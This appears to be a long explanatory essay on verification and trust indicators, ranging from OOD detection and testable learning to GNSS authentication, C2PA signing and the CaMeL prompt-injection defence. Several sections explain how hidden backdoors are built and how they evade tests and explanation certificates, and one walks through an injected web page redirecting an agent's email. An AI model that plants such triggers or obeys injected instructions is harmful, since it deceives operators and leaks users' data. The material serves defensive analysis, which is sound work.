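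Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem, even one that may use any rule. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

Stronger assumptions change the answer:

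| What the engineer can assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
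| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

The algorithms behind the positive results accept an input only if it would be familiar in every situation that fits the training data and the assumptions. For example, if unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from the familiar region, the algorithm can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. This resembles the neighbour method of Virani and colleagues, except that the distance comes from an assumption about the world.

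The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it needs enough examples to cover the familiar region. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1, familiar inputs can occur anywhere in that range, and τ is 0.1. With one feature, five well-placed examples cover everything. Full coverage takes at least 32 examples with two features and about four billion with ten. Real pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pictures, so covering them takes fewer examples than covering 3,072 unrestricted values would, but the engineer still has to know τ.

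A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region is convex, the algorithm can accept everything between its training examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because a polygon with its corners on the disc's edge contains no other points of that edge. Requiring the distribution of inputs to have a density rules out that case, since the edge of a convex region then has zero probability. But distributions with a density can still come very close to that case, so nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough.

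The guarantee for separated inputs also covers an attacker's inputs, provided they are more than τ away. Adversarial examples can violate this assumption, whether we measure distance between pictures or between their internal representations.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and the usual tests have convenient properties of this kind. An operator can't assume that those properties hold in a new setting, or use data from the old setting to check whether they do.

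### Accepting a whole batch

An operator who receives inputs in batches could instead ask whether the classifier will do well on the new population as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives algorithms that test this without labels for the new inputs. Each algorithm receives labelled training examples and an unlabelled batch, then either rejects the batch or returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions for a chosen error limit ε and failure probability δ.

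*Soundness* requires the algorithm to have probability at most δ of accepting a batch and returning a classifier whose error rate on the new population exceeds ε. *Completeness* requires the algorithm to accept with probability at least 1 − δ when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything. Neither condition limits how often the algorithm rejects batches from a population that differs from the training data but on which the classifier would do well.

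One of the simplest examples uses a *halfspace*, a rule that divides inputs with a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, the rule is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(v \cdot x)$$

where *v* is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary. The training inputs have a standard normal distribution, and the true rule is some halfspace of this kind. The test works as follows:

1. Use the training examples to estimate the direction so accurately that the true *v* almost certainly lies within a small distance of the estimate. For *d* features, that distance is about ε<sup>3/2</sup>/(10√*d*).
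2. For each new input, check whether all the halfspaces within that distance of the estimate give the same answer.
3. Reject the batch if they disagree on more than 3ε/4 of its inputs. Otherwise, return the estimated halfspace.

The test is sound because the true rule is one of the halfspaces it compares, so the estimate can be wrong only where those halfspaces disagree. In an accepted batch, they disagree on at most 3ε/4 of the inputs, and the remaining ε/4 allows for differences between the batch and the population it was drawn from. The test is complete because normally distributed inputs rarely fall close enough to the boundary for the halfspaces to disagree. The number of examples the test needs grows only moderately with the number of features.

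Suppose there are two features and training has fixed the boundary to within 1 degree on either side. The halfspaces then disagree in two wedges, each 2 degrees wide. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, about 1.1% of them fall in these wedges. With an error limit of 4%, the test rejects a batch if more than 3% of its inputs fall there. It would accept a batch that lies entirely outside the wedges, even if every input were far from the training data.

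An OOD detector would probably flag every input in that last batch, although the classifier would label them all correctly. The test can accept them because it uses the form of the true rule to determine which unfamiliar inputs matter.

That knowledge is a strong assumption. If the labels in the new population follow a different rule, an operator can't detect this from unlabelled inputs. Klivans and colleagues also consider cases where no rule in the class fits perfectly. In their analysis, λ is the smallest sum of training error and new-population error that any single rule in the class can achieve. The error limit then becomes a constant times λ, plus ε, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. An operator can't measure λ without labels from the new population.

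For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare *moments*, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of *x*₁² or *x*₁*x*₂. If the new moments are close enough to the training moments, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is another polynomial, and its average depends only on the moments. So two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also nearly agree on the new data. The method also requires that polynomials just above and below the true rule stay close on average.

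The method covers decision trees and combinations of several halfspaces, for particular training distributions. But with 100 features, there are about 4.6 million averages of products of up to four features. For some classes, no efficient test exists. The time to learn a convex set from normally distributed data grows roughly like 2 to the power √*d*, while the time to test it under distribution shift grows at least like 2 to the power of a multiple of *d*.

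The soundness guarantee holds for any new population, including one that an attacker designed, as long as the batch is a random sample from it. But the guarantee applies only to average error. If the limit is 1%, ten wrong answers in a thousand are acceptable, and all ten could be on the pictures that matter most to an attacker. The guarantee also doesn't cover a population that changes after the test.

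### A guarantee for each answer

In 2022, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced *robustly reliable learners*, which attach a guarantee to each answer and abstain when they can't give one. In the original version, an attacker may alter some of the training examples, and each answer comes with the number of alterations it can withstand.

Suppose body length alone separates foxes from badgers in a set of pictures. Every animal at or above some unknown length is a badger, and every shorter one is a fox. The training data contain ten foxes, with lengths 51 to 60, and ten badgers, with lengths 71 to 80. A new animal measures 75. Any rule that labels it a fox has a cut-off above 75, so it disagrees with the training data on the five badgers from 71 to 75. If an attacker altered at most four training examples, the true rule disagrees with at most four examples in the data, so its cut-off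 can't be above 75. The learner therefore answers "badger" and guarantees that answer against up to four alterations.

For an animal of length 80, the guarantee holds for up to nine alterations. For an animal of length 66, some cut-offs that fit all the training data classify it as a fox and others as a badger, so the learner abstains even if it assumes there is no attacker.

A related version protects against changes to the new input. If the training data are genuine, the true cut-off is above 60 and no higher than 71. An animal that appears to measure 75 is certainly a badger if the attacker shifted its length by at most 4, because its true length is at least 71. Unlike randomised smoothing, this learner can guarantee a correct answer, because it assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class.

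The guarantees depend on different assumptions:

| Method | True rule | Training data | New inputs and attacker | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance within τ of an example | Unfamiliar inputs are more than τ from the familiar region | Genuine | Any inputs that respect the distance τ | No unfamiliar input passes |
| Testable learning | In a known class, or close to it | Genuine, usually with a known distribution | Random sample from any population | Low average error |
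| Robustly reliable, altered training data | In a known class | Up to the stated number of alterations | Attacker may submit any input | Each answer is right |
| Robustly reliable, altered inputs | In a known class | Genuine | Attacker may move an input by the stated distance | Each answer is right |

The assumption that the class contains the true rule is hard to satisfy usefully for photographs. A simple class such as halfspaces almost certainly doesn't contain the rule that separates foxes from jackals. A class of large neural networks may contain something close to it, but it also contains networks that fit every training picture and label almost any new one differently from each other. A learner that allowed for all of these networks would abstain nearly all the time.

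### Backdoors that tests can't find

An operator who did not train the model may have to judge it by testing it. The supplier could have added a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can add a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

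Roughly, the supplier adds a digital signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as a possible signature on it. A picture can hold both in the last bits of its pixel values, where nobody will see them. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original classifier. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so a tester without it will almost certainly never find an input on which the two models differ. For instance, guessing a valid 128-bit code would take about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> tries on average.

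This limit comes from computing time. The two models behave differently on some inputs, which a tester could find by trying every input. A tester who could read the model's code might also notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues constructed other backdoors for certain simple kinds of network that stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights, if a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

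These results prove that undetectable backdoors are possible, but a careless attacker may still leave a backdoor that ordinary tests can find. An operator may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. For example, randomizing the last bits of every pixel value would destroy a signature stored there, although an attacker could try to hide the signature in a part of the picture that survives.

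### The separation theorem

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (preprint, August 2026) that checking a model's answers can never be enough to certify it. They define *prediction-side certificates* as anything an evaluator can calculate from the inputs, correct labels and model outputs in the test population, such as accuracy, calibration and the guarantees of conformal prediction. According to their theorem, a reliable model and a compromised one can have identical prediction-side certificates, yet differ greatly in which features they rely on and how well they work after deployment.

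The proof adds a feature that is always zero in the test population. Its weight is zero in the reliable model and large in the compromised one. The weight has no effect when the feature is zero, so the two models give the same answer to every test input. After deployment, the feature is sometimes 1, which changes the compromised model's answers. In a demonstration with a small classifier and a weight of 8, the two models matched exactly in testing, but setting the feature to 1 reduced the compromised model's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.41. Adding 8 to the raw score can move a probability from about 5% to over 99%.

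The construction is a fair model of a simple backdoor, and the conclusion about test data is correct. But most of that conclusion follows directly from the definition, because if two models give the same answers to all the test inputs, any number calculated from those answers will be the same. The theorem formalises the fact that a test on one population can't reveal behaviour that appears only outside it.

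Shakhovska and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can certify a closed model against such failures before deployment without access to its internal workings. This conclusion depends on limiting the evaluator to inputs from the test population. An evaluator who can submit other inputs could find the large weight in a small classifier with a dozen or so queries, by setting each feature to 1 in turn. A secret phrase in a language model would be much harder to find this way, and a signature practically impossible. The cryptographic result is therefore the stronger limit on testing, because it holds even when the evaluator can choose any input.

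The proposed remedy is an *explanation certificate*, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to each feature and compares the resulting profile with a reference. In the theorem, the reference is the reliable model's profile. The evaluator therefore needs a trustworthy profile in advance, which an operator who buys a model may not have.

A slightly different trigger would also defeat the certificate. Instead of adding 8*v* to the score, where *v* is the hidden feature, a network could use a ReLU unit to add

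$$16 \cdot \max(0,\; v - 0.5)$$

This still adds 8 when *v* is 1, but it adds nothing when *v* is 0, and a small change in *v* from 0 has no effect. The model therefore has the same sensitivity to every feature as the reliable model on all the test inputs, so both kinds of certificate pass.

The experiments in the preprint give the remedy only limited support. In one, a classifier predicted which messages from Telegram channels would be forwarded most, and an attacker planted a rare cue in some of the training messages. As the attacker poisoned more of them, the share of the attacker's messages that the model misclassified as popular rose from 28% to 88%. The explanation profile's distance from its reference also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, while the standard measure of prediction reliability barely changed. But the certificate's limit is 0.20, so it would still have passed the compromised model.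 In another test, an unpoisoned classifier trained on 2,400 messages also had a distance of 0.18, so lowering the limit enough to catch the attack could also reject unpoisoned models.

Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. With the phrase in 20% of the training examples for one class, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, while the prediction measure on clean text hardly changed. The explanation check also missed the trigger because it used only clean text, which the researchers report as a limit of their method. An explanation check of this kind would need inputs that contain the trigger to expose it, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase may be unable to supply them.

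## What makes an indicator hard to imitate?

External tests can miss a hidden fault, so an operator may do better to choose an indicator that an unreliable source can't easily produce. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such an indicator is possible. His example was an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be.

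Suppose each worker in one group produces 1 for an employer and each worker in another group produces 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 each and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, 0.5 each. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y*\* raises any worker's pay by 1.

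| Education required (*y*\*) | Cost to less productive workers | Cost to more productive workers | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Nobody |
| 1.5, after studying gets cheaper for the less productive | 0.75 | 0.75 | Everyone |

The employer's rule works when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. In general, an indicator separates reliable from unreliable senders when

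$$c_R < B < c_U$$

where *B* is the benefit of passing, and *c<sub>R</sub>* and *c<sub>U</sub>* are the costs of passing for a reliable and an unreliable sender. If the two kinds of sender gain different amounts, each cost has to be compared with that sender's own benefit.

In the last row, someone has started selling finished coursework, which halves the cost for the less productive group. Everyone now qualifies, and the employer overpays half the staff if the groups are the same size. Raising the requirement can't restore the indicator, which depended on the difference in cost between the groups. Both groups now face the same costs, so they will always make the same choice.

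The rule can also fail if the reward for passing grows. If passing became worth 2 instead of 1, the less productive workers would pay the 1.5 it costs them, even though that cost had not changed.

Many of the indicators in earlier sections don't meet Spence's condition. An attacker can write in the style of a model's reasoning or paste a newspaper's logo onto a picture with almost no effort. The condition also has no bearing on accidental imitation, because no one chooses to imitate the indicator when an unfamiliar picture happens to get a high confidence score.

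### What a digital signature proves

Forging a digital signature takes far more computation than producing a genuine one. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message, software reduces it to a short fingerprint with a *hash function*, then uses the private key to compute a signature from the fingerprint. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

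Signing takes a small fraction of a second, but forging a signature would take roughly 10<sup>19</sup> years at a trillion steps a second with keys of a common strength.

If the signer has kept the private key secret, a valid signature proves that the signer signed this exact message. It doesn't prove that the message is true. If a ranger signs a report of a lynx that was really a fox, the signature is still valid. It also doesn't prove that the message is new, because the signature remains valid when someone sends the message again.

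An attacker therefore has little reason to attack the mathematics. Stealing the key or tricking a genuine signer into signing something false may be much easier, and resending an old message takes almost no effort. In Spence's condition, *c<sub>U</sub>* is the cost of the easiest of these methods.

### Galileo's authenticated messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets civilian receivers check where its navigation messages came from. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025, and since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times, so a driver who wants to hide extra hours has a reason to deceive it.

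The satellites have little room for authentication data. Each one can send 40 bits of it every two seconds, or 600 bits in a 30-second block called a subframe. An ordinary signature takes 512 bits, so signing every message this way would use most of that space. A message authentication code can be much shorter, but the receiver needs the secret key to check it. If every receiver had the key, anyone could extract it and forge messages.

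OSNMA solves this by publishing each key after the satellites have finished using it:

1. Galileo's operators start with a random secret key and apply a hash function repeatedly to produce a chain, with *K<sub>i</sub>* = Hash(*K*<sub>*i*+1</sub>). They sign the last key they compute, *K*<sub>0</sub>, with an ordinary digital signature.
2. A satellite sends navigation data in one subframe and a short code for that data, called a tag, in the next.
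3. In the subframe after that, it releases the key that produced the tag. The satellites release the keys in the opposite order from the one in which the operators computed them.
4. The receiver hashes the new key until it reaches *K*<sub>0</sub> or another key it has already verified. It then uses the new key to recompute the tag and checks that the two tags match.

Anyone can compute *K*<sub>4</sub> from *K*<sub>5</sub> with one hash, but finding *K*<sub>5</sub> from *K*<sub>4</sub> would take an impractical amount of guessing, so an attacker can't work out the next key from those already released.

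Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags for the period it covers. The receiver has to be sure that the data and tag arrived before the key's release, so it needs a reasonably accurate clock. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set the limit on clock error at 30 seconds. Receivers with less accurate clocks can use special tags whose keys are released five minutes later. A receiver whose clock doesn't meet even that looser limit must not use OSNMA.

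The receiver's security therefore depends partly on its clock. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check shows only that the signal and the receiver's clock agree, not that either is right. The guidelines also warn about correcting the clock with the time computed from authenticated messages, because that time is not itself authenticated.

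### Replaying genuine signals

OSNMA authenticates the contents of the messages but not their arrival times, so the tags remain valid when an attacker rebroadcasts genuine signals.

In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, who work for the receiver manufacturer Hexagon, report on a field test of their prototype receiver in Norway in September 2023. The receiver raised an alarm whenever attackers forged navigation messages or authentication data. When the attackers rebroadcast genuine signals, the authentication still worked as designed, and the receiver reported the messages as authentic while computing a false position.

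Rebroadcast satellite signals have to arrive later than the genuine ones, so an attacker can only add delay, as Psiaki and Humphreys explain. The attacker can still make a satellite seem too close, because the receiver also solves for its own clock error. Suppose the attacker delays one satellite's signal by 990 microseconds, another's by 1,010, and the rest by amounts that fit the same false position. The receiver can attribute 1,000 microseconds of the delay to its clock, so the first satellite seems 3 km too close and the second 3 km too far away.

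OSNMA's clock check can't catch this. A delay of 10 microseconds changes the measured distance by 3 km, and the check allows an error of 30 seconds. The drift checks described earlier might catch a sudden jump of a millisecond, which is one reason to combine them with authentication.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that OSNMA does not by itself guarantee that a position is authentic. It restricts the service to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement OSNMA.

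Authentication also has to be available when the receiver needs it. In the Hexagon tests, the receiver could authenticate 99.87% of satellite messages on an open rooftop but less than 79% between tall buildings downtown. It could not check the rest because it had missed some of the data it needed. Rejecting every unauthenticated message would therefore cause many false alarms in a city, but accepting them would let an attacker avoid the check by disrupting reception.

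Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will also cover the ranging signal. To measure a signal's travel time, a receiver looks for a long pattern called a ranging code. Civilian codes are public, so an attacker can transmit one at any moment. *Authentication Security of PRF GNSS Ranging* (Anderson, 2025) analyses codes that depend on a secret held only by the broadcaster. An attacker can't predict such a code, so they have to wait for the satellite to transmit it before they can copy it.

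Galileo will encrypt the code on one of its signals and distribute pieces of that code over the internet, locked with OSNMA keys that have not yet been released. Once a satellite releases the right key, the receiver can unlock a piece and use it to measure the range. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began in December 2025, with encryption planned for all but three satellites during 2026.

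Encrypting ranging signals stops an attacker from fabricating them in advance, but the attacker can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. Psiaki and Humphreys note that rebroadcasting can work even against encrypted military signals.

### Challenge and response

A satellite broadcasts the same signal to everyone, and a receiver can't send it a question to check that the signal is new. A checker that can send questions can defeat simple replay by making them unpredictable. For example, an electronic lock can send a random number to a key card. The card uses its secret key to compute a code from that number, and the lock checks the code. A recording of an old code won't work because the next number will be different.

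An ordinary pressure sensor has no secret key, but its readings can be tested by making a physical change to the plant and checking the response. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli considered a controller that predicts sensor readings and raises an alarm when its predictions are too far off. They showed that in many plants an attacker can replay readings from normal operation without triggering the alarm, because the controller's predictions soon start to follow the recording.

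Their remedy, later called *physical watermarking*, adds a small random change to each command:

$$u_k = u_k^* + e_k$$

Here *u*\*<sub>*k*</sub> is the normal command and *e<sub>k</sub>* is the random change. Live readings will show the effect of this change, but a recording contains the effects of old changes, which are unrelated to the new ones.

Suppose that in a simplified plant, each change *e<sub>k</sub>* appears in full in the next reading. Let *z<sub>k</sub>* be that reading minus the value the controller would have expected without the change. The controller can average the products *e<sub>k</sub>z<sub>k</sub>* over many readings. If the changes are +0.5 or −0.5 at random, the average will be about 0.25 for live readings and about 0 for a recording.

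Ordinary noise makes both averages vary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.125, about 200 readings are enough to keep both false accepts and false alarms below one in a thousand. Doubling the changes to +1 or −1 and raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the number needed to about 80. But the larger changes double the variance of the readings, while the smaller ones increase it by only 25%. The operator has to decide how much extra disturbance to accept to detect a replay sooner.

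An attacker who sees each change before sending a reading, and has a good model of the plant, can pass the check by removing the old change's effect from the recording and adding the current one's. The average then returns to 0.25. Stuxnet-style malware that sits between the controller and the valves would be in a good position to do this.

Predicting the changes works as well for an attacker as seeing them. In the example, an attacker who guesses the sign correctly 75% of the time produces an average of 0.125, which is right at the threshold, so they would pass about half the time. The operator therefore needs a random number generator that the attacker can't predict or read, and a path to the equipment that the attacker can't observe.

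Even a secret challenge doesn't catch every false reading, because it tests whether the readings respond to the plant, not whether they are accurate. If the attacker adds a constant error to live readings, the effects of the random changes are still there, and the readings will pass the watermark check.

An attacker may also pass a challenge to the genuine respondent. Car thieves do this with keyless entry systems by relaying the radio exchange between a car outside and a key inside the house. The key's answer is genuine and new, but the car wrongly treats it as a sign that the key is nearby. To judge the key's distance, a car can measure how long the answer takes. Radio waves travel 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, and the signal has to travel both ways, so an answer that arrives 100 nanoseconds late could have come from a key 15 metres farther away.

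### The browser padlock

A reliable cryptographic check backed the browser padlock, but people took the padlock as evidence of something the check did not verify. Netscape introduced a lock symbol in the 1990s to show that a web page had arrived over an encrypted connection. To set up such a connection today, a website presents a *certificate*, a signed statement that links its public key to a domain name. The browser checks the certificate and makes the site prove that it has the matching private key.

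If all this succeeds, the user has an encrypted connection to a server that can act for the domain name in the address bar. A fraudster who registers a name that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. The check would catch someone trying to impersonate the bank's real domain, but it was not designed to assess whether a domain's owner is honest.

For years, the padlock was a rough sign of an established business, because certificates cost money and took some effort to get. In 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering free, automatic certificates. This helped make encryption normal across the web, but it also removed most of the difference in cost between honest and fraudulent sites. The security company PhishLabs found padlocks on 49% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier.

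Certificate authorities also sold *extended validation* certificates, for which they checked a company's legal identity. Browsers showed the company's name beside the padlock. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll spent about $177 to register a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payment company, and obtain one of these certificates. The certificate was accurate, but most people would have thought of the other Stripe. Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar in 2019.

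Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with an icon that looks like settings sliders. More than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows already used encryption, so the padlock did little to tell pages apart. Google also reported that nearly all phishing sites used encryption and that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood what the padlock meant.

Chrome continued to warn users about unencrypted connections. Warning about a specific danger is a better use of the check than prominently marking encrypted connections, which encourages people to assume that everything else is fine too.

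### Signed photographs

Camera makers have begun to sign photographs so that viewers can check where they came from. Many use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) that attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later edits. *Photo news*, from heise online, compares this standard with the browser padlock and notes that both rely on certificates.

Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to combine an unsigned image from another camera with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The result looked like the unsigned image but had a valid signature.

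Horshack left the cryptography intact. The signature correctly showed that the Z6 III had produced the file, but a viewer would have concluded that the camera had photographed the scene. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports two remaining problems. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. The available verification tools also didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the false pictures. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed verification.

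Revocation also affects honest photographers. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of origin. Once some cameras with valid keys will sign anything, a checker can't tell which signatures are misleading and has to reject them all.

A camera can collect more evidence about the scene. Sony's Camera Verify service, which opened to individual photographers in December 2026, also checks whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. This should make it harder to pass off a photograph of a screen as a real scene, but it wouldn't detect actors staging an event on a real street or a caption with the wrong date.

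### Permissions outside the model

A signature could show a language model who wrote a web page, but the model might still obey an instruction hidden in the page. Ordinary software can instead track where each piece of data came from and decide what the model may do with it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

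CaMeL divides the work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The other model extracts the information the plan needs from untrusted material, such as emails and web pages. It can't call tools or send instructions to the planner. A separate program, the *interpreter*, runs the plan.

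Suppose a user asks an agent to send this week's private wildlife report to the reserve's warden, whose address is on a shared web page. The plan might look like this:

1. Get the report from the user's files.
2. Have the reading model find the warden's address on the web page.
3. Send the report to that address.

An attacker who can edit the page might add an instruction to delete the user's files. The instruction would have no effect, because the plan has no step that deletes anything and the reading model can't add one. But the attacker could replace the warden's address with their own. The plan would stay the same, and the report would go to the attacker.

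To prevent this, the interpreter attaches a label, called a *capability*, to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies the call. Here, the policy could require that every recipient already has permission to read the report. The attacker's address would fail this check, and the system could ask the user what to do.

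The attacker can write anything on the page, including a claim that the new address has permission, without changing the label. The label isn't part of the text, and the interpreter doesn't take it from the model's answer. Role confusion makes tags in a prompt unreliable because the model has to interpret them. With CaMeL, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the software or the policy.

This protection makes the agent less capable. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks such as email, banking and travel bookings. An undefended system completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL, so the loss depends partly on the models and the implementation. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

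These figures don't include the work of writing policies or answering requests for approval. If a policy is too strict, the user will see many false alarms and may start approving every request without reading it. If it is too loose, the interpreter will allow harmful actions even though it enforces the policy correctly.

The guarantee also depends on the program that enforces it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prove where information can flow. For example, an error in one step can change which steps run next, so an attacker who can influence whether the error occurs may learn or reveal something without direct access to the data. The paper suggests using a more restrictive language with stronger built-in checks.

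CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so a user who copies a malicious instruction into the request lets it shape the plan. When the task is only to summarise a web page, an attacker can put false statements on the page and get them into the summary without triggering any forbidden action. The label will correctly record that the information came from that page, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

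## How much trust should a passing indicator earn?

An operator who knows where a message came from, or that an input has passed a check, still has to decide whether to act on it. That decision depends on how common unreliable inputs are, how often they pass, and how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs: 9,700 ordinary, 200 unfamiliar and 100 from attackers. For simplicity, treat every ordinary input as reliable and all the others as unreliable. The indicator passes 95% of the ordinary inputs, 20% of the unfamiliar ones and 10% of those from attackers. That makes 9,265 passes, of which 50 are unreliable, or 0.54%.

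If the attackers learn how the indicator works and get 98% of their inputs past it, as attackers have done with some image detectors, the share of passes that are unreliable rises to 1.5%. If they also send 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, leaving 8,800 ordinary ones, that share reaches 10.9%.

| Situation | Ordinary passes | Unfamiliar passes | Attacked passes | Unreliable before the check | Unreliable among passes |
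|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers ignore the indicator | 9,215 | 40 | 10 | 3% | 0.54% |
| Attackers adapt | 9,215 | 40 | 98 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Attackers adapt and send more | 8,360 | 40 | 980 | 12% | 10.9% |

In general, let *u* be the share of inputs that are unreliable, *f* the rate at which they pass, and *t* the rate at which reliable inputs pass. The chance that a passed input is unreliable is

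$$q = \frac{u f}{u f + (1-u)\,t}$$

Engineers can measure *t* on ordinary inputs, and it stays at 95% in all three situations. Attackers partly control *f* and *u*. In the last row, a pass lowers the chance of unreliability only from 12% to 10.9%.

### The decision threshold

Suppose acting on a reliable input gains a benefit *B*, acting on an unreliable one causes a loss *L*, and the fallback gains and loses nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if

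$$(1-q)B - qL > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad q < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If a mistaken action loses 99 times as much as a correct one gains, the threshold is 1%. A passed check therefore justifies acting in the first situation, where *q* is 0.54%, but not in the second, where it is 1.5%. Acting on every pass would gain 4,265*B* in total in the first situation and lose 4,447*B* in the second.

The check passes in both situations, so the operator needs some other way to judge how likely an attack is. With 9,700 ordinary and 200 unfamiliar inputs, 55 inputs from adaptive attackers are enough to push *q* above 1%. An operator who can't rule out 55 such inputs shouldn't act on a pass alone when a mistake does this much harm. The same pass might still justify an action whose mistakes do less harm. If the harm from a mistake were only nine times the benefit of a correct action, the threshold would be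 10%, and acting would be worthwhile in the second situation too.

### Two indicators from the same input

An operator might add a second indicator, with the same pass rates as the first, to make a pass more convincing. If the two indicators' errors are independent within each group of inputs, about 8,754 ordinary, 8 unfamiliar and 1 attacked input pass both checks in the first situation, and only 0.10% of these double passes are unreliable. But if the second indicator passes exactly the same inputs as the first, the unreliable share stays at 0.54%, even though the operator still sees two passed checks.

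Two indicators that use the same input often make the same mistakes. A blurred picture can mislead both, and an attacker can search for one change that gets an input past both. The second indicator helps only if it rejects unreliable inputs that passed the first, so engineers have to test it on those inputs.

Language models that act as judges show how much agreement can overstate the evidence. Developers often ask several models to assess the same text and trust a verdict that most of them share. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

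$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when their correlation, ρ, is zero, and this effective number falls to one as ρ rises to one. However many judges there are, their effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

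People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. Difficult pairs can also make judges fail together even when the judges have no deeper similarity. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of the datasets.

More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

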